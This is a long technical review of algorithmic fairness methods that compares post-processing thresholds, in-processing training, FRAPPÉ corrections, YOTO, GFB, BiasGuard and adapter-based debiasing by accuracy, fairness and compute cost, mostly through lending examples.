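| A: ordinary gradient boosting | 83% | 30 points |
| B: neural network with fairness training | 81% | 5 points |
| C: logistic regression with corrected thresholds | 77% | 0 points |

B's four-point accuracy advantage over C could come entirely from either of two differences other than fairness training. C began as a weaker type of model, and its thresholds had to remove the gap completely, while B was allowed to keep 5 points of it.

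### Unprocessing

To remove the difference in base models, Cruz and Hardt reverse the fairness correction, a step they call unprocessing. They keep the scores of a model produced by fairness training and choose the thresholds for each group that give the highest accuracy, with no fairness condition. The result estimates how accurate the underlying scores are.

Suppose unprocessing raises model B to 82.5%. The researcher can now compare B with A, since neither is constrained, and finds that A has slightly better scores. The researcher then sets thresholds on A's scores that permit a gap of 5 points and compares the result with the original B, which is equally strict. If fairness training had produced an improvement that thresholds cannot reproduce, the original B would perform better.

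Permitting a gap of exactly 5 points required some new work, because popular software offered only exact equality for post-processing. Cruz and Hardt wrote the problem as a linear program, a type of optimization that standard software solves quickly. For every group a, the program chooses a false positive rate FPRₐ and a true positive rate TPRₐ that thresholds on the scores can achieve, with some random decisions if necessary. If every error counts the same, it minimises

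P(Y = 0) · FPR + P(Y = 1) · (1 − TPR)

where FPR and TPR are the rates over all groups together. For every pair of groups a and b, the solution must satisfy

|FPRₐ − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPRₐ − TPR_b| ≤ r

The permitted gap r is the trade-off level. When r = 0, every group must have the same two rates, so a group whose outcomes the model predicts well gets the same rates as the group it predicts worst. The lender can usually achieve this only by making some decisions at random. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, allowing r = 0.05 removed the need for random decisions.

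They split each census dataset into 60% for training, 20% for choosing thresholds and 20% for testing. After unprocessing all 1,000 models, they selected the most accurate one regardless of its fairness, then calculated thresholds for a series of permitted gaps, one percentage point apart.

The results also suggest that fairness training gained nothing because the long training produced scores much like those of an ordinary model, combined with different cut-offs. On the census income task, models trained with FairGBM or the reductions method at first had clearly smaller gaps and lower accuracy than ordinary models, but the two sets overlapped after unprocessing.

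However, the most accurate model sometimes used a fairness method. Among the five census tasks with four groups, ordinary gradient boosting was most accurate on two, a model that used a pre-processing method on two others, and a model that used the grid-search form of reductions on the fifth. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes improve accuracy simply because they use more computing. A lender might get the same benefit by tuning its ordinary model for longer, but Cruz and Hardt did not test this.

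### How far this explains the disagreement

In the detailed results of Islam and colleagues, some methods enforce fairness more strictly than others. The table gives their averages on Adult for some of the methods that aim at demographic parity. The last column is the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates.

| Method | Type | Accuracy | Ratio of rates |
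|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | None | 84% | 0.27 |
| Changing decisions near the cut-off | Post-processing | 76% | 0.95 |
| Covariance constraint, fairness fixed | In-processing | 76% | 0.95 |
| Covariance constraint, accuracy loss limited | In-processing | 82% | 0.74 |
| Reductions | In-processing | 80% | 0.90 |
| Candidate model with a statistical check | In-processing | 72% | 0.98 |

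Post-processing and the covariance constraint have the same accuracy at a ratio of 0.95. A looser version of the constraint gains six points of accuracy by leaving a much larger disparity, and an average over the in-processing methods mixes these levels of strictness. The reductions method seems to have a real advantage over post-processing here, since it is four points more accurate at only a slightly lower ratio.

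The post-processing method for equalized odds reduced accuracy on Adult from 84% to 78% but barely changed the gaps it is meant to remove. The gap in true positive rate was 10 points, compared with 9 for the uncorrected model, and the gap in true negative rate was 7 points, compared with 8. This suggests a problem with the implementation or the way the method was fitted. Islam and colleagues also describe the method as working from yes-or-no predictions, and the example of Woodworth and colleagues showed that such a correction can lose information that thresholds on a score would keep.

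Different base models probably explain less of the conflict. The post-processing methods started from logistic regression, and the covariance constraint also produces a linear model, so neither had much of an advantage. Cruz and Hardt's study is the better test of what thresholds can achieve, because it compares methods at equal strictness, uses far more data and gives every method 50 attempts.

### Where slower training may still be worth it

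Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. They argue that gradient boosting on such data produces scores close to the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues proved that thresholds are nearly optimal under that condition. Scores from a network trained on images or text may be further from the true probabilities. On MEPS, the smallest dataset, the margin of error was wide enough to hide a modest advantage for fairness training.

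They also measured fairness only as equalized odds. Their software could handle other definitions that depend on the decision, the outcome and the group, but they did not test whether thresholds would have as clear an advantage under those definitions. The method does not cover definitions based on how a model treats similar individuals.

The most practical limit of post-processing is that the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the law may forbid it to use that information. Islam and colleagues measured how often a decision would change if only the recorded sex were different. On the Adult dataset, decisions would change for about 35% of people under post-processing for equalized odds, compared with 7% under ordinary logistic regression and none under the covariance constraints, which don't use the attribute for predictions. This is a good reason to accept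 longer training if the lender is not allowed to treat men and women differently.

This benefit doesn't extend to every in-processing method. For the reductions method the figure was 16 to 18%.

Longer training also did not protect against bad data. Islam and colleagues put errors into half of the African-American defendants' records in the COMPAS training data and a tenth of the others. Most pre-processing and in-processing methods lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy, and those that aimed at equal error rates lost 8 to 20% on their fairness measure. Errors in age and prior convictions barely affected the fairness of post-processing, but its fairness scores fell by 5 to 10% when race and outcomes were missing and had to be filled in.

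### What tuning costs

The time for one training run does not include the search for a good trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark devoted to in-processing, gives an idea of how large that search can be. Its 45,079 runs on tables, images and text took 14,428 GPU hours, or about 19 minutes per run.

The benchmark tested 14 weights from 0.2 to 4 for penalties on the gap between groups, and 15 weights from 50 to 1,000 for the HSIC penalty. At the average of 19 minutes per run, 14 runs take about four and a half hours. Repeating each with ten random seeds would take about 45 hours. A model for loan applications would probably need much less time, since the average includes image networks with as many as 152 layers.

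Multiple random seeds are necessary because fairness varied more between runs than accuracy did, on both tabular and image data. With ordinary training on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the demographic parity gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4. A single run could easily make a method that had no effect appear to halve the gap. Han and colleagues advise against using this dataset to assess fairness. It is one of the three datasets on which Islam and colleagues compared accuracy.

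With most methods, a larger fairness weight reliably produced a smaller gap. A lender with one target could therefore use binary search, which might take about four runs instead of 14. HSIC gave the best trade-offs overall, especially on tabular data.

Adversarial debiasing was the exception, because its results were scattered and changing the weight did not move them consistently along a curve. A halving search assumes that more weight means less unfairness, so here it could discard the half that contains the right setting. The lender would have to try many settings and keep whichever model happened to be acceptable. Two methods with the same time per run can therefore take very different amounts of time to reach a target.

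Control was also weaker on text. In an experiment with online comments, changing the weight did not affect the demographic parity gap, though it did affect a related measure based on the ratio of the two groups' rates.

Han and colleagues also compared the accuracies that five earlier papers reported on the Adult dataset and found differences of up to 17 points, which they attribute to how the researchers prepared and split the data. The largest difference is several times the 2 to 5% difference between types of method, so readers can't tell which method is better by comparing results from separate papers.

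### Certified individual fairness in 2025

In more recent work, one kind of fairness training takes very little computing time. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, train neural networks for individual fairness, which they define as never changing a prediction when only a person's sensitive attribute changes. They aim to prove this for every possible input, including people who are not in the data.

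The method starts with a network whose weights are close to zero. A separate program checks that this network is fair, which is easier to prove before training. During training, the algorithm randomly replaces some of the recorded sensitive attributes. It sets the probability of replacement so that the attribute's influence on the weights cancels out on average.

On Adult, 100 passes through the data took about 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training. An older method with a weaker guarantee took 497 seconds, about four times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 83.2% on Adult and from 72.5% to 67.8% on COMPAS.

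The 2% does not include the time spent checking the starting network, which ranged from 2.3 to 38.1 minutes depending on the dataset. The longest check, on Adult, took about 19 times as long as the training. A team could presumably reuse the checked network whenever it retrains with the same inputs and sensitive attributes, but a new sensitive attribute would require a new check.

The 2% figure also doesn't apply to demographic parity or equalized odds, since a model that ignores sex can still approve far fewer women than men. Islam and colleagues point out that methods trivially satisfy a definition like Zhang and Sun's if they discard the sensitive attribute before training, which a lender could do without extra computation. Zhang and Sun compared their method with ordinary networks that received the attribute as an input, so they did not show what it adds beyond leaving the attribute out.

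### Thresholds in eight domains in 2026

If adjusting thresholds works as well as Cruz and Hardt found, most users of tabular data could avoid slow training. A September 2026 study by Narla tested how well threshold adjustment works with standard software and default settings. It applied Fairlearn's threshold tool to logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting in eight evaluations, including ones in lending, criminal justice and healthcare. The study measured fairness and accuracy but did not time the methods.

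When the original demographic parity gap exceeded 20 points, the tool narrowed it in nine of 14 cases. Five of those 14 cases use the same law school data, which the study evaluated twice. When the original gap was below 5 points, the tool widened it in three of four cases. For agricultural loans with gradient boosting, the gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

Most of the failures at high gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could change the reported gap sharply. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

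The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results. The tool had chosen its thresholds on the same records the forest had memorised, and the gap for new students grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. Choosing the thresholds on separate records reduced the gap to 0.7 points. Cruz and Hardt had used separate records from the start, which may partly explain why their results were so consistent.

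On the law school data, the gap narrowed by 96 to 97% for all three models, but gradient boosting lost 15.9 points of accuracy and logistic regression 14.8, while the random forest lost only 1.0. Some of this loss is unrelated to fairness, because Narla set the tool to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight however rare one is, whereas the original models used an ordinary cut-off.

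On Lending Club, a dataset of consumer loans, gradient boosting predicted default for under 4% of borrowers before the same correction, and more often for those with low incomes. Afterwards it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender who followed the corrected predictions would turn away ten times as many people as before.

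This does not contradict Cruz and Hardt, whose thresholds minimised ordinary errors and could leave a chosen gap in place. But to save the computer time, a lender's staff have to choose the right objective, hold back data for the thresholds, and check the number of approvals as well as the gap.

### From public datasets to industrial training

Training the models in these benchmarks costs little. At an assumed price of ten cents per processor hour, training all 11,000 of Cruz and Hardt's models would cost about $2,050, or 19 cents each. A lender with a few million rows of tabular data could probably afford even the reductions method.

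The figures cannot be transferred to a company that trains a large neural network on billions of records. The ratios might carry over better than the minutes, but they come from decision trees trained on single processor cores and may not hold for a network spread over hundreds of graphics processors. If they did hold, a method that needs 10 to 100 times as long would lengthen a ten-minute run to between 100 minutes and 17 hours, and a week-long run to between ten weeks and almost two years.

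Benchmark timings also exclude the time needed to obtain demographic data and access to the training code. The researchers started with datasets that already recorded each person's sex or race, and with training code they could change. A company may need months to obtain both.

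## Experiments on changing the fairness setting without retraining the whole model

A lender that changes the fairness setting of a trained model may not have to retrain the whole model. It can fit a small correction on top of the model, train a single model that covers many fairness settings, or adjust predictions one at a time. Researchers have tested all three approaches, and some also timed full retraining in the same experiments.

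### A correction on top of a finished model

FRAPPÉ, the method of Ţifrea and colleagues, freezes the base model and adds the output of a second, much smaller model to its score:

fair score(x) = base score(x) + T(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's features and T for the correction. For a yes-or-no decision, the scores are log-odds. If the base model gives an applicant a score of −0.2 (a 45% chance of repaying), a correction of 0.3 raises the score to 0.1 (52%), and the lender approves the loan.

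A lender would use the method in four steps:

1. Train a base model for accuracy, or take one that already exists.
2. Choose an in-processing penalty, such as MinDiff, and a weight λ.
3. Fit T to minimise the average distance between the corrected and original scores, plus λ times the penalty on the corrected scores.
4. When the fairness setting changes, go back to step 2 and fit a new T.

Step 3 replaces the prediction loss with the distance from the original scores. The lender can calculate this distance using only the applicants' features and the base model's scores, without knowing who repaid. The penalty still requires group labels and, for equal opportunity, outcomes.

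Any penalty that works for in-processing also works here, and the base model can be any type. A lender could therefore use MinDiff to fit a correction to a random forest, which can't be trained with MinDiff directly.

### Why the correction can match full retraining

For generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues prove that this substitution loses nothing. The average prediction loss in these models has the form

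L(θ) = F(θ) − θ · G

F depends on the parameters θ and the applicants' features. G is an average over the past loans, and it is the only part that depends on how the loans turned out. (Squared error has one more term, which doesn't depend on θ and so doesn't affect the minimum.)

Call the base model's parameters θ_b. They minimise L, so the slope of L is zero there, which means that the slope of F equals G:

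∇F(θ_b) = G

The base model has therefore already absorbed everything the outcomes contribute to the loss. The proof measures the distance between two models by how far F rises above its tangent at θ_b, a quantity called the Bregman divergence:

D(θ, θ_b) = F(θ) − F(θ_b) − ∇F(θ_b) · (θ − θ_b)

Putting G in place of ∇F(θ_b) and rearranging gives

D(θ, θ_b) = [F(θ) − θ · G] − [F(θ_b) − θ_b · G] = L(θ) − L(θ_b)

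The distance is the extra prediction loss compared with the base model. Since L(θ_b) is fixed, the in-processing objective and the correction's objective differ only by a constant. The same θ therefore minimizes both for every penalty and every λ, so they have the same trade-off curve.

Suppose three defaulted loans cost the lender 1, 2 and 6 thousand dollars, and its model predicts the same loss t for every default. The average squared error is (t − 3)² + 4.67, so the base model is t = 3. If the lender adds a penalty of t², the best value is t = 1.5. It could find this value from the base model, without the three loan records, by minimising (t − 3)² + t².

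With more complicated models, the lender still needs applicants' features to calculate F. It also has to keep the base model, because a model trained for one fairness setting doesn't have this property.

The theorem applies only when the correction is as flexible as the base model, and it doesn't cover neural networks. In experiments, Ţifrea and colleagues added a much simpler correction, a linear one with one weight per feature, to networks with about 33,000 weights in their hidden layers. On four datasets about income, reoffending and school results, the trade-off curves were similar to those from retraining the whole network with the same penalty.

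A complex base model with a linear correction also gave better trade-offs than a linear model trained in full with the penalty. The base model evidently supplied most of the accuracy, which left the correction with a simpler task.

### The time saved on Adult

Ţifrea and colleagues timed two penalties on the Adult census data: MinDiff, and a method by Cho and colleagues that estimates the approval gap from smoothed score distributions. They ran each penalty at eight trade-off levels with ten random seeds, for 80 consecutive runs on a machine with 32 processors. The FRAPPÉ times include training the base model.

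| Penalty | Full retraining, 80 runs | FRAPPÉ, 80 runs | Full retraining, per run | FRAPPÉ, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinDiff | 85.4 min | 11.7 min | 64 s | 9 s |
| Cho and colleagues | 113.4 min | 14.8 min | 85 s | 11 s |

FRAPPÉ's correction was more than seven times as fast as full retraining, but full retraining took only about a minute per model. Even with full retraining, a lender with a model of this size could switch to another fairness definition and test eight trade-off levels with ten seeds each in under two hours. At ten cents per processor hour, the 80 MinDiff runs would cost about $4.60 with full retraining and 60 cents with FRAPPÉ. A difference of four dollars seems very unlikely to stop a company from using a fairness method.

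The time saved grows with the size of the base model. If the base model took two weeks to train, 80 full runs would take about three years of machine time. With FRAPPÉ, the lender would train it once, calculate its scores on the fitting data, and then fit 80 corrections. Those might take minutes if a linear correction were still enough. The Adult results don't establish that it would be, since a larger model may be unfair in ways that one weight per feature can't correct. In some of the tests on tabular data, a correction with a hidden layer did better than a linear one.

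### Group labels for fitting and for predicting

Every change, even to λ alone, requires refitting the correction on data with group labels. For a new sensitive attribute, the lender must first collect labels for that attribute, which could easily take longer than the 64 seconds of training.

FRAPPÉ helped when group labels were scarce. In one test on Adult, Ţifrea and colleagues kept the group labels for only 0.1% of the training records, fewer than 50 people. In-processing with MinDiff then did no better than a crude baseline that gives the favourable outcome to some randomly chosen applicants, whatever the model predicts. FRAPPÉ reached similarly small gaps between groups with much better accuracy.

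The FRAPPÉ paper attributes the difference to overfitting. A full network can satisfy the fairness penalty on a few dozen people without becoming fairer to anyone else, and stopping training early to prevent this leaves the network worse at its main task. With FRAPPÉ, the base model has already finished learning to predict, and the small correction has less capacity to memorise.

Once the lender has fitted the correction, it can make predictions without knowing anyone's group, which isn't possible with group thresholds. However, the correction partly reconstructs the group from other features. On Adult it was highly correlated with sex, and among people of the same sex it varied with features that predict income, such as age, education and marital status. The experiments can't settle whether a lender may legally use such a correction where the law forbids using sex itself.

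### Training once for every trade-off level

Another approach makes the trade-off level an input to the model. It comes from work at Google on problems such as image compression, where a smaller file means a worse picture. Researchers usually trained a separate network for each balance between size and quality. Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proposed training one network on many balances at once, a method known as YOTO after their paper *You Only Train Once*.

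Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, applied YOTO to fairness. For each batch of training data, the computer draws a random λ between 0.000001 and 10. It uses this λ as the weight on the fairness penalty and also feeds it into the model through two small networks. One of these produces a scale and the other a shift, and the model changes its internal values accordingly:

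new value = scale(λ) × old value + shift(λ)

Over thousands of batches, the model learns to classify at every λ in the range. After training, the lender can enter any λ in that range and immediately get the matching classifier. In theory, one large enough network can do as well as separate networks trained for each level, but Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice whether a network is large enough.

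In their experiments, training the YOTO model took about 105 minutes on average, against about 100 minutes for one ordinary model with a penalty. They trained 40 ordinary models to draw each curve, which adds up to about 67 hours, compared with less than two hours for the YOTO model. Its training time ranged from five minutes on Adult and on COMPAS to an hour and a half on photographs of celebrities and six hours on online comments. At those speeds, training 40 models would take 3 hours and 20 minutes for Adult and ten days for the comments.

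The resulting curves mostly agreed with those of separately trained models. On the Adult dataset, however, 54% of the models trained separately for equalized odds had better trade-offs than those estimated to be possible from the YOTO model. This may be because the YOTO model for Adult and COMPAS was a logistic regression in which λ could only scale and shift the final score. As long as the scale is positive, changing λ keeps people in the same ranking and only moves the cut-off they all share. Training a separate model can also change the ranking.

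Taufiq and colleagues train two ordinary models at randomly chosen fairness settings, in addition to the adjustable model, for a total of three training runs instead of 40. If either ordinary model does better than the adjustable one, they widen their estimate of what is achievable.

A network whose fairness setting can be changed after training may also need to be larger. Sakata and Fukuchi report that in the original YOTO experiments the network typically had to be about twice as wide to match networks trained for a single setting. Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, which adds computation to every prediction the lender makes. Taufiq and colleagues don't report needing extra width.

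A YOTO model works only for the penalty used in training. Taufiq and colleagues trained a separate model for each fairness definition, and a new sensitive attribute would also require retraining. In principle, a lender could prepare for some of these changes by training a loan model that accepts several weights, such as one for sex and another for age. *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) includes a similar example, a network that redraws photographs in an artistic style and accepts five separate weights. But the lender would have to identify every penalty it might need before training, and a regulator could later require one it had not anticipated.

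*You Only Debias Once* (2025) uses a different method to let users change the fairness setting without retraining. Training finds a line between an accurate set of weights and a fair one, and the user then picks a point on that line. Here too, users can adjust only the level of the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

### Features shaped for later threshold changes

Group thresholds let a lender change the trade-off level in seconds, but their main weakness is that they may lose more accuracy than in-processing. In June 2026, Sakata and Fukuchi proposed reducing that loss with Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), which trains the model so that later threshold changes work better.

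Suppose exact demographic parity requires a threshold of 0.7 in group 0. The lender then refuses an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying, and this decision is right 40% of the time, whereas approval would be right 60% of the time. If the lender later permits a gap and lowers the threshold below 0.6, it gets those 20 points back. For an applicant with probability R the amount is |2R − 1|, and the central theorem adds these amounts up:

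accuracy at gap δ = accuracy at gap 0 + average of |2R − 1| for decisions that change back

The average is over all applicants, with zero for everyone whose decision stays the same.

The lender might refuse ten of 100 applicants in this group only because of the strict threshold. If all ten have a probability of 0.68, lowering the threshold slightly gets them approved and gains 3.6 correct decisions on average. If they all have a probability of 0.55, the lender has to lower the threshold much further and gains only one correct decision on average. The group's approval rate rises by ten percentage points either way. A model therefore gives a better trade-off if the applicants affected by the fairness rule have scores close to the strictest threshold.

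GFB trains the network to produce this pattern. It divides the network into feature layers, which transform the applicant's data, and a final part, which turns the result into a score. It trains both for accuracy, but when training the feature layers it adds a penalty for any score between 0.5 and the strictest threshold, in proportion to the score's distance from that threshold. The strictest threshold changes as the scores change, so the algorithm recalculates it at every step.

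The theorem describes only the accuracy a lender regains by permitting a larger gap. Reshaping the features could also lower the accuracy at gap 0. The method relies on the prediction loss to prevent this, so its overall benefit has to be measured experimentally.

When the lender changes the permitted gap, GFB finds the new thresholds with the same halving search used for ordinary group thresholds, which takes O(n log n) operations for n scores. On CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the search took 0.05 seconds, after 50 minutes of training on a modern graphics processor. Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB with two in-processing methods that need a new model for each permitted gap. FairBiNN, which trains some layers for accuracy and others for fairness, took 37 minutes per model, and EPO, which steers training towards a chosen balance, took 76 minutes.

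Covering ten fairness levels would take about six hours with FairBiNN and almost 13 with EPO. On the Adult dataset, it would take 17 and 19 minutes respectively, compared with less than two minutes for GFB. These times exclude tuning.

The experiments compared whole curves by hypervolume, which is the area between a curve and the worst corner of the chart, where accuracy is low and the gap is large. A larger hypervolume is better. The table gives averages over five runs with ten levels each.

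| Dataset | Group thresholds | YOTO | FairBiNN | EPO | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.692 | 0.773 | 0.820 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.888 | 0.846 | 0.858 |
| Adult (tabular) | 0.785 | 0.649 | 0.755 | 0.724 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 0.760 | 0.644 | 0.841 | 0.819 | 0.816 |

GFB had a higher average than ordinary group thresholds and YOTO on all four datasets. Compared with the methods that need retraining, it had the highest average on CelebA and Adult, a lower average than FairBiNN on UTKFace, and the third-highest average on COMPAS. It also produced fewer poor models along the curve than either retraining method on every dataset.

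On tabular data, however, its advantage over plain thresholds was modest. The difference on Adult was 0.016, while each method's standard deviation between runs was about 0.04. On COMPAS the average difference was larger, but in the median run it was only 0.002. These results fit Cruz and Hardt's finding that thresholds are hard to beat on tabular data. The clearest gain was on CelebA.

YOTO performed poorly, but it might have done better with a wider network. The description of the networks mentions no extra width for YOTO, although Sakata and Fukuchi note that it typically needs a network twice as wide.

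The experiments cover only demographic parity, with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. The theory extends to equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, but not to equalized odds. With more than two groups, or with groups that combine several attributes, the best fair classifier no longer has such a simple threshold form, and Sakata and Fukuchi expect extending the method to take substantial work. GFB also uses separate parameters and thresholds for each group, so the lender has to know each applicant's group.

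### Correcting predictions one at a time

A company that buys its predictions from a vendor can't retrain the model. *BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fairness correction for this situation that requires only sending records to the model and reading its predictions.

Suppose the loan model gives a woman a 0.44 chance of repaying. BiasGuard submits her record again with the sex changed to male. If the decision stays the same, her score doesn't change. If the second score is high enough for approval, say 0.53, BiasGuard looks for similar male applicants in a pool of artificial records that a generative model produced to resemble the real data. If the loan model gives these men an average score of 0.58, her final score is halfway between 0.44 and 0.58, or 0.51, and the lender approves her.

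Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested BiasGuard on random forests with five public datasets. The equalized odds gap shrank by 31% on average, and accuracy fell by 0.09%. On COMPAS, the gap between men and women fell from 13.5 points to about 9, and on Adult, the gap by race fell from 5.7 to 5.1. BiasGuard changed few decisions. On Adult, it changed 173 out of more than 32,000.

They also report that group thresholds did worse, raising the gap on Adult from 5.7 to 14.1 points. But this may not have been a fair test. On all five datasets, the thresholds brought the two groups' rates of positive decisions almost level, with ratios from 0.94 to 1.01, as one would expect if the software had been set to aim for demographic parity. Thresholds that aim for equalized odds might have done much better on the comparison's measure. The thresholds tested still beat BiasGuard on COMPAS, with a gap of 4.4 points.

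The method moves computation from training to prediction, so predictions took 11 to 31 times as long as without it. On the Adult dataset, a prediction took about 3 milliseconds per person instead of 0.3. That difference wouldn't matter to a lender with a few thousand applications a day, but it could matter to a website that scores millions of visitors an hour.

A more serious limitation is that BiasGuard looks for unfairness by changing the recorded sex, which can alter a prediction only if the model uses sex as an input. Many lenders leave it out, often because the law requires them to, and BiasGuard would never change their models' decisions, however large the gap between men and women. A lender that does use sex as an input would also have to record it for every applicant.

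The tests used benchmark data rather than a live service, although the title refers to production systems. Narla's study of threshold correction also used benchmark data.

### What each method has to refit

The methods differ most in how they handle a new fairness definition or a new attribute. The table includes ordinary group thresholds for comparison.

| Method | New trade-off level | New fairness definition | New sensitive attribute | Group needed for each prediction |
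|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAPPÉ | Refit the correction | Refit the correction | Refit the correction, with new group labels | No |
| YOTO | Nothing to refit | Retrain the model | Retrain the model | No |
| GFB | Recalculate the thresholds | Retrain to keep its advantage | Retrain the model | Yes |
| BiasGuard | No setting to change | No setting to change | Train new generators of artificial records | Yes |
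| Group thresholds | Recalculate the thresholds | Recalculate the thresholds | Recalculate the thresholds, and perhaps recalibrate the model | Yes |

Only FRAPPÉ and group thresholds avoid full retraining for all three kinds of change. Thresholds are quicker to adjust and simpler to explain, so a lender that knows its applicants' groups and is allowed to use them has little reason to choose anything else for tabular data. FRAPPÉ is more useful when the lender has group labels for some past applicants but can't use them in new decisions, or when it wants a fairness definition that thresholds can't express, such as one based on a continuous attribute. Ţifrea and colleagues tested FRAPPÉ with one such attribute, the share of an ethnic group in a city's population, on a model that predicts violent crime.

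A lender that expects to change only the trade-off level has more methods to choose from. But it would have to plan for this before training, because YOTO and GFB both change how the original model learns. They can't help a lender that hears from its regulator after training an ordinary model.

### Retraining time and adoption

All of these papers promote a way to avoid retraining, and some describe retraining as a bigger problem than their own experiments show. Taufiq and colleagues write that earlier methods need "hundreds if not thousands of models" for a good trade-off curve, but their own comparisons used 40 per method. Ţifrea and colleagues call retraining "often infeasible", but it took about a minute in their experiments. They may well be right about much larger models, and they are certainly right about models that a company can't access. The tabular experiments support neither point,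 because the models were small and the researchers had full control of the training.

The experiments show that a team can often change its fairness setting with a fraction of the computation needed to retrain the whole model. None of them measured adoption, so they don't show how many organisations rejected in-processing because of retraining, or whether any began using a fairness method once they no longer had to retrain.

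If retraining were the main obstacle, teams should have adopted these newer methods more readily than the older ones. Group thresholds are an even better test because they have offered a way to avoid retraining since 2016 and are available in free software. Evidence from companies and the people who build their models is needed to show whether companies use group thresholds more than in-processing, and what reasons they give.

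## Experiments with large pretrained models

A team that builds on a large pretrained model starts with weights that another organisation trained on a broad collection of text or images, then fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for its own task. Full retraining would mean repeating the other organisation's work, often without its data. For example, a hypothetical pretraining run on 1,000 graphics processors for 30 days would use 720,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour, the run would cost $1.44 million, and repeating it for each of eight fairness-accuracy trade-off levels would bring the total to $11.5 million.

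Adjusting a finished model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. In the experiments of *Fairness Mediator* (2025), fine-tuning a language model with 13 billion parameters took about 15 hours per sensitive attribute. Even with a server of eight data-centre GPUs, the researchers trained only a small added part of the model because their computing resources were limited. *Debias It Yourself* (2026), which studies cognitive biases rather than unfairness between groups, needed a few hundred GPU-hours for all its experiments on three language models. Wan and colleagues consider it sometimes infeasible to retrain a pretrained model, so the realistic options are to tune part of it or correct its output.

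### Intra-processing

Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) introduced the term "intra-processing" in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* for methods that take a trained model and a dataset, usually not the original training data, and return a model with changed weights. Their example is a court that uses someone else's model to predict reoffending. The court may have no right to see the training data, but it has its own records of who reoffended and may prefer a different fairness measure from other courts.

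They proposed three algorithms. Each looks for the highest balanced accuracy among models whose bias is below a limit, which was 0.05 in the experiments:

- Random perturbation multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, finds the best cut-off for the resulting scores, and repeats. It keeps the best version.
- Layer-wise optimization searches for better weights in one layer at a time, with boosted trees predicting which weights are worth testing. Searching the whole network this way would be too expensive.
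- Adversarial fine-tuning trains a second model to estimate how biased the first one is on a batch of data. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

On tabular data, all three methods tended to do well with settings that let each run for about 30 minutes. They sometimes beat post-processing on the measure it was designed for. However, the post-processing methods were not given the 0.05 limit, and Cruz and Hardt later found that post-processing had no such disadvantage on tabular data when they set its thresholds with an explicit permitted gap.

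Savani and colleagues used a network pretrained on general photographs to detect smiles in CelebA. Adversarial fine-tuning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 0.92, while random perturbation and layer-wise optimization stayed below 0.6. The uncorrected network scored about 0.53, close to chance, so a large part of the improvement probably came from learning to recognise smiles. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a model that already detected smiles well would lose.

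They also turned the standard form of adversarial debiasing into an intra-processing method, mainly by starting from trained weights and lowering the learning rate.

### Adapters and removable subnetworks

Fine-tuning every weight produces another full-sized model for each fairness setting. An adapter avoids this by adding a small trainable network to a frozen model, much as FRAPPÉ adds a correction to a frozen score. The most common variant for large models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

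new weights = W + B · A

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many.

In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) trained one adapter for the task, one for each sensitive attribute, and then a fusion layer to combine them. Removing the debiasing adapters and the fusion layer restores the original model. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) instead stored a sparse set of changes to the model's existing weights, which a user can add or subtract.

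Both groups tested BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on predicting people's occupations from their biographies. They measured bias by training a separate classifier to predict each person's sex from the model's internal representation, a task on which chance accuracy is 50%.

| Study and method | Parameters trained or kept | Accuracy on occupations | Accuracy in recovering sex |
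|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues: ordinary fine-tuning | All | 85.1% | 67.2% |
| Full fine-tuning with debiasing | All | 84.2% | 58.4% |
| Adapters and fusion layer | 22% trained | 84.9% | 58.9% |
| Hauzenberger and colleagues: ordinary fine-tuning | All | 84.1% | 67.2% |
| Full fine-tuning with debiasing | All | 84.2% | 56.9% |
| Subnetwork added to a finished model | At most 1% kept | 84.5% | 61.6% |
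| Subnetwork trained alongside the model | 0.27% kept | 84.2% | 53.7% |

The adapters removed almost as much information about sex as full fine-tuning did, and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The subnetworks' percentages describe storage and don't show that training took less computation, because training starts with a possible change to every weight and prunes most of them later. The best subnetwork result came from training the main model at the same time, which a team with a finished model would not do. A subnetwork added to a finished model removed less information than full fine-tuning.

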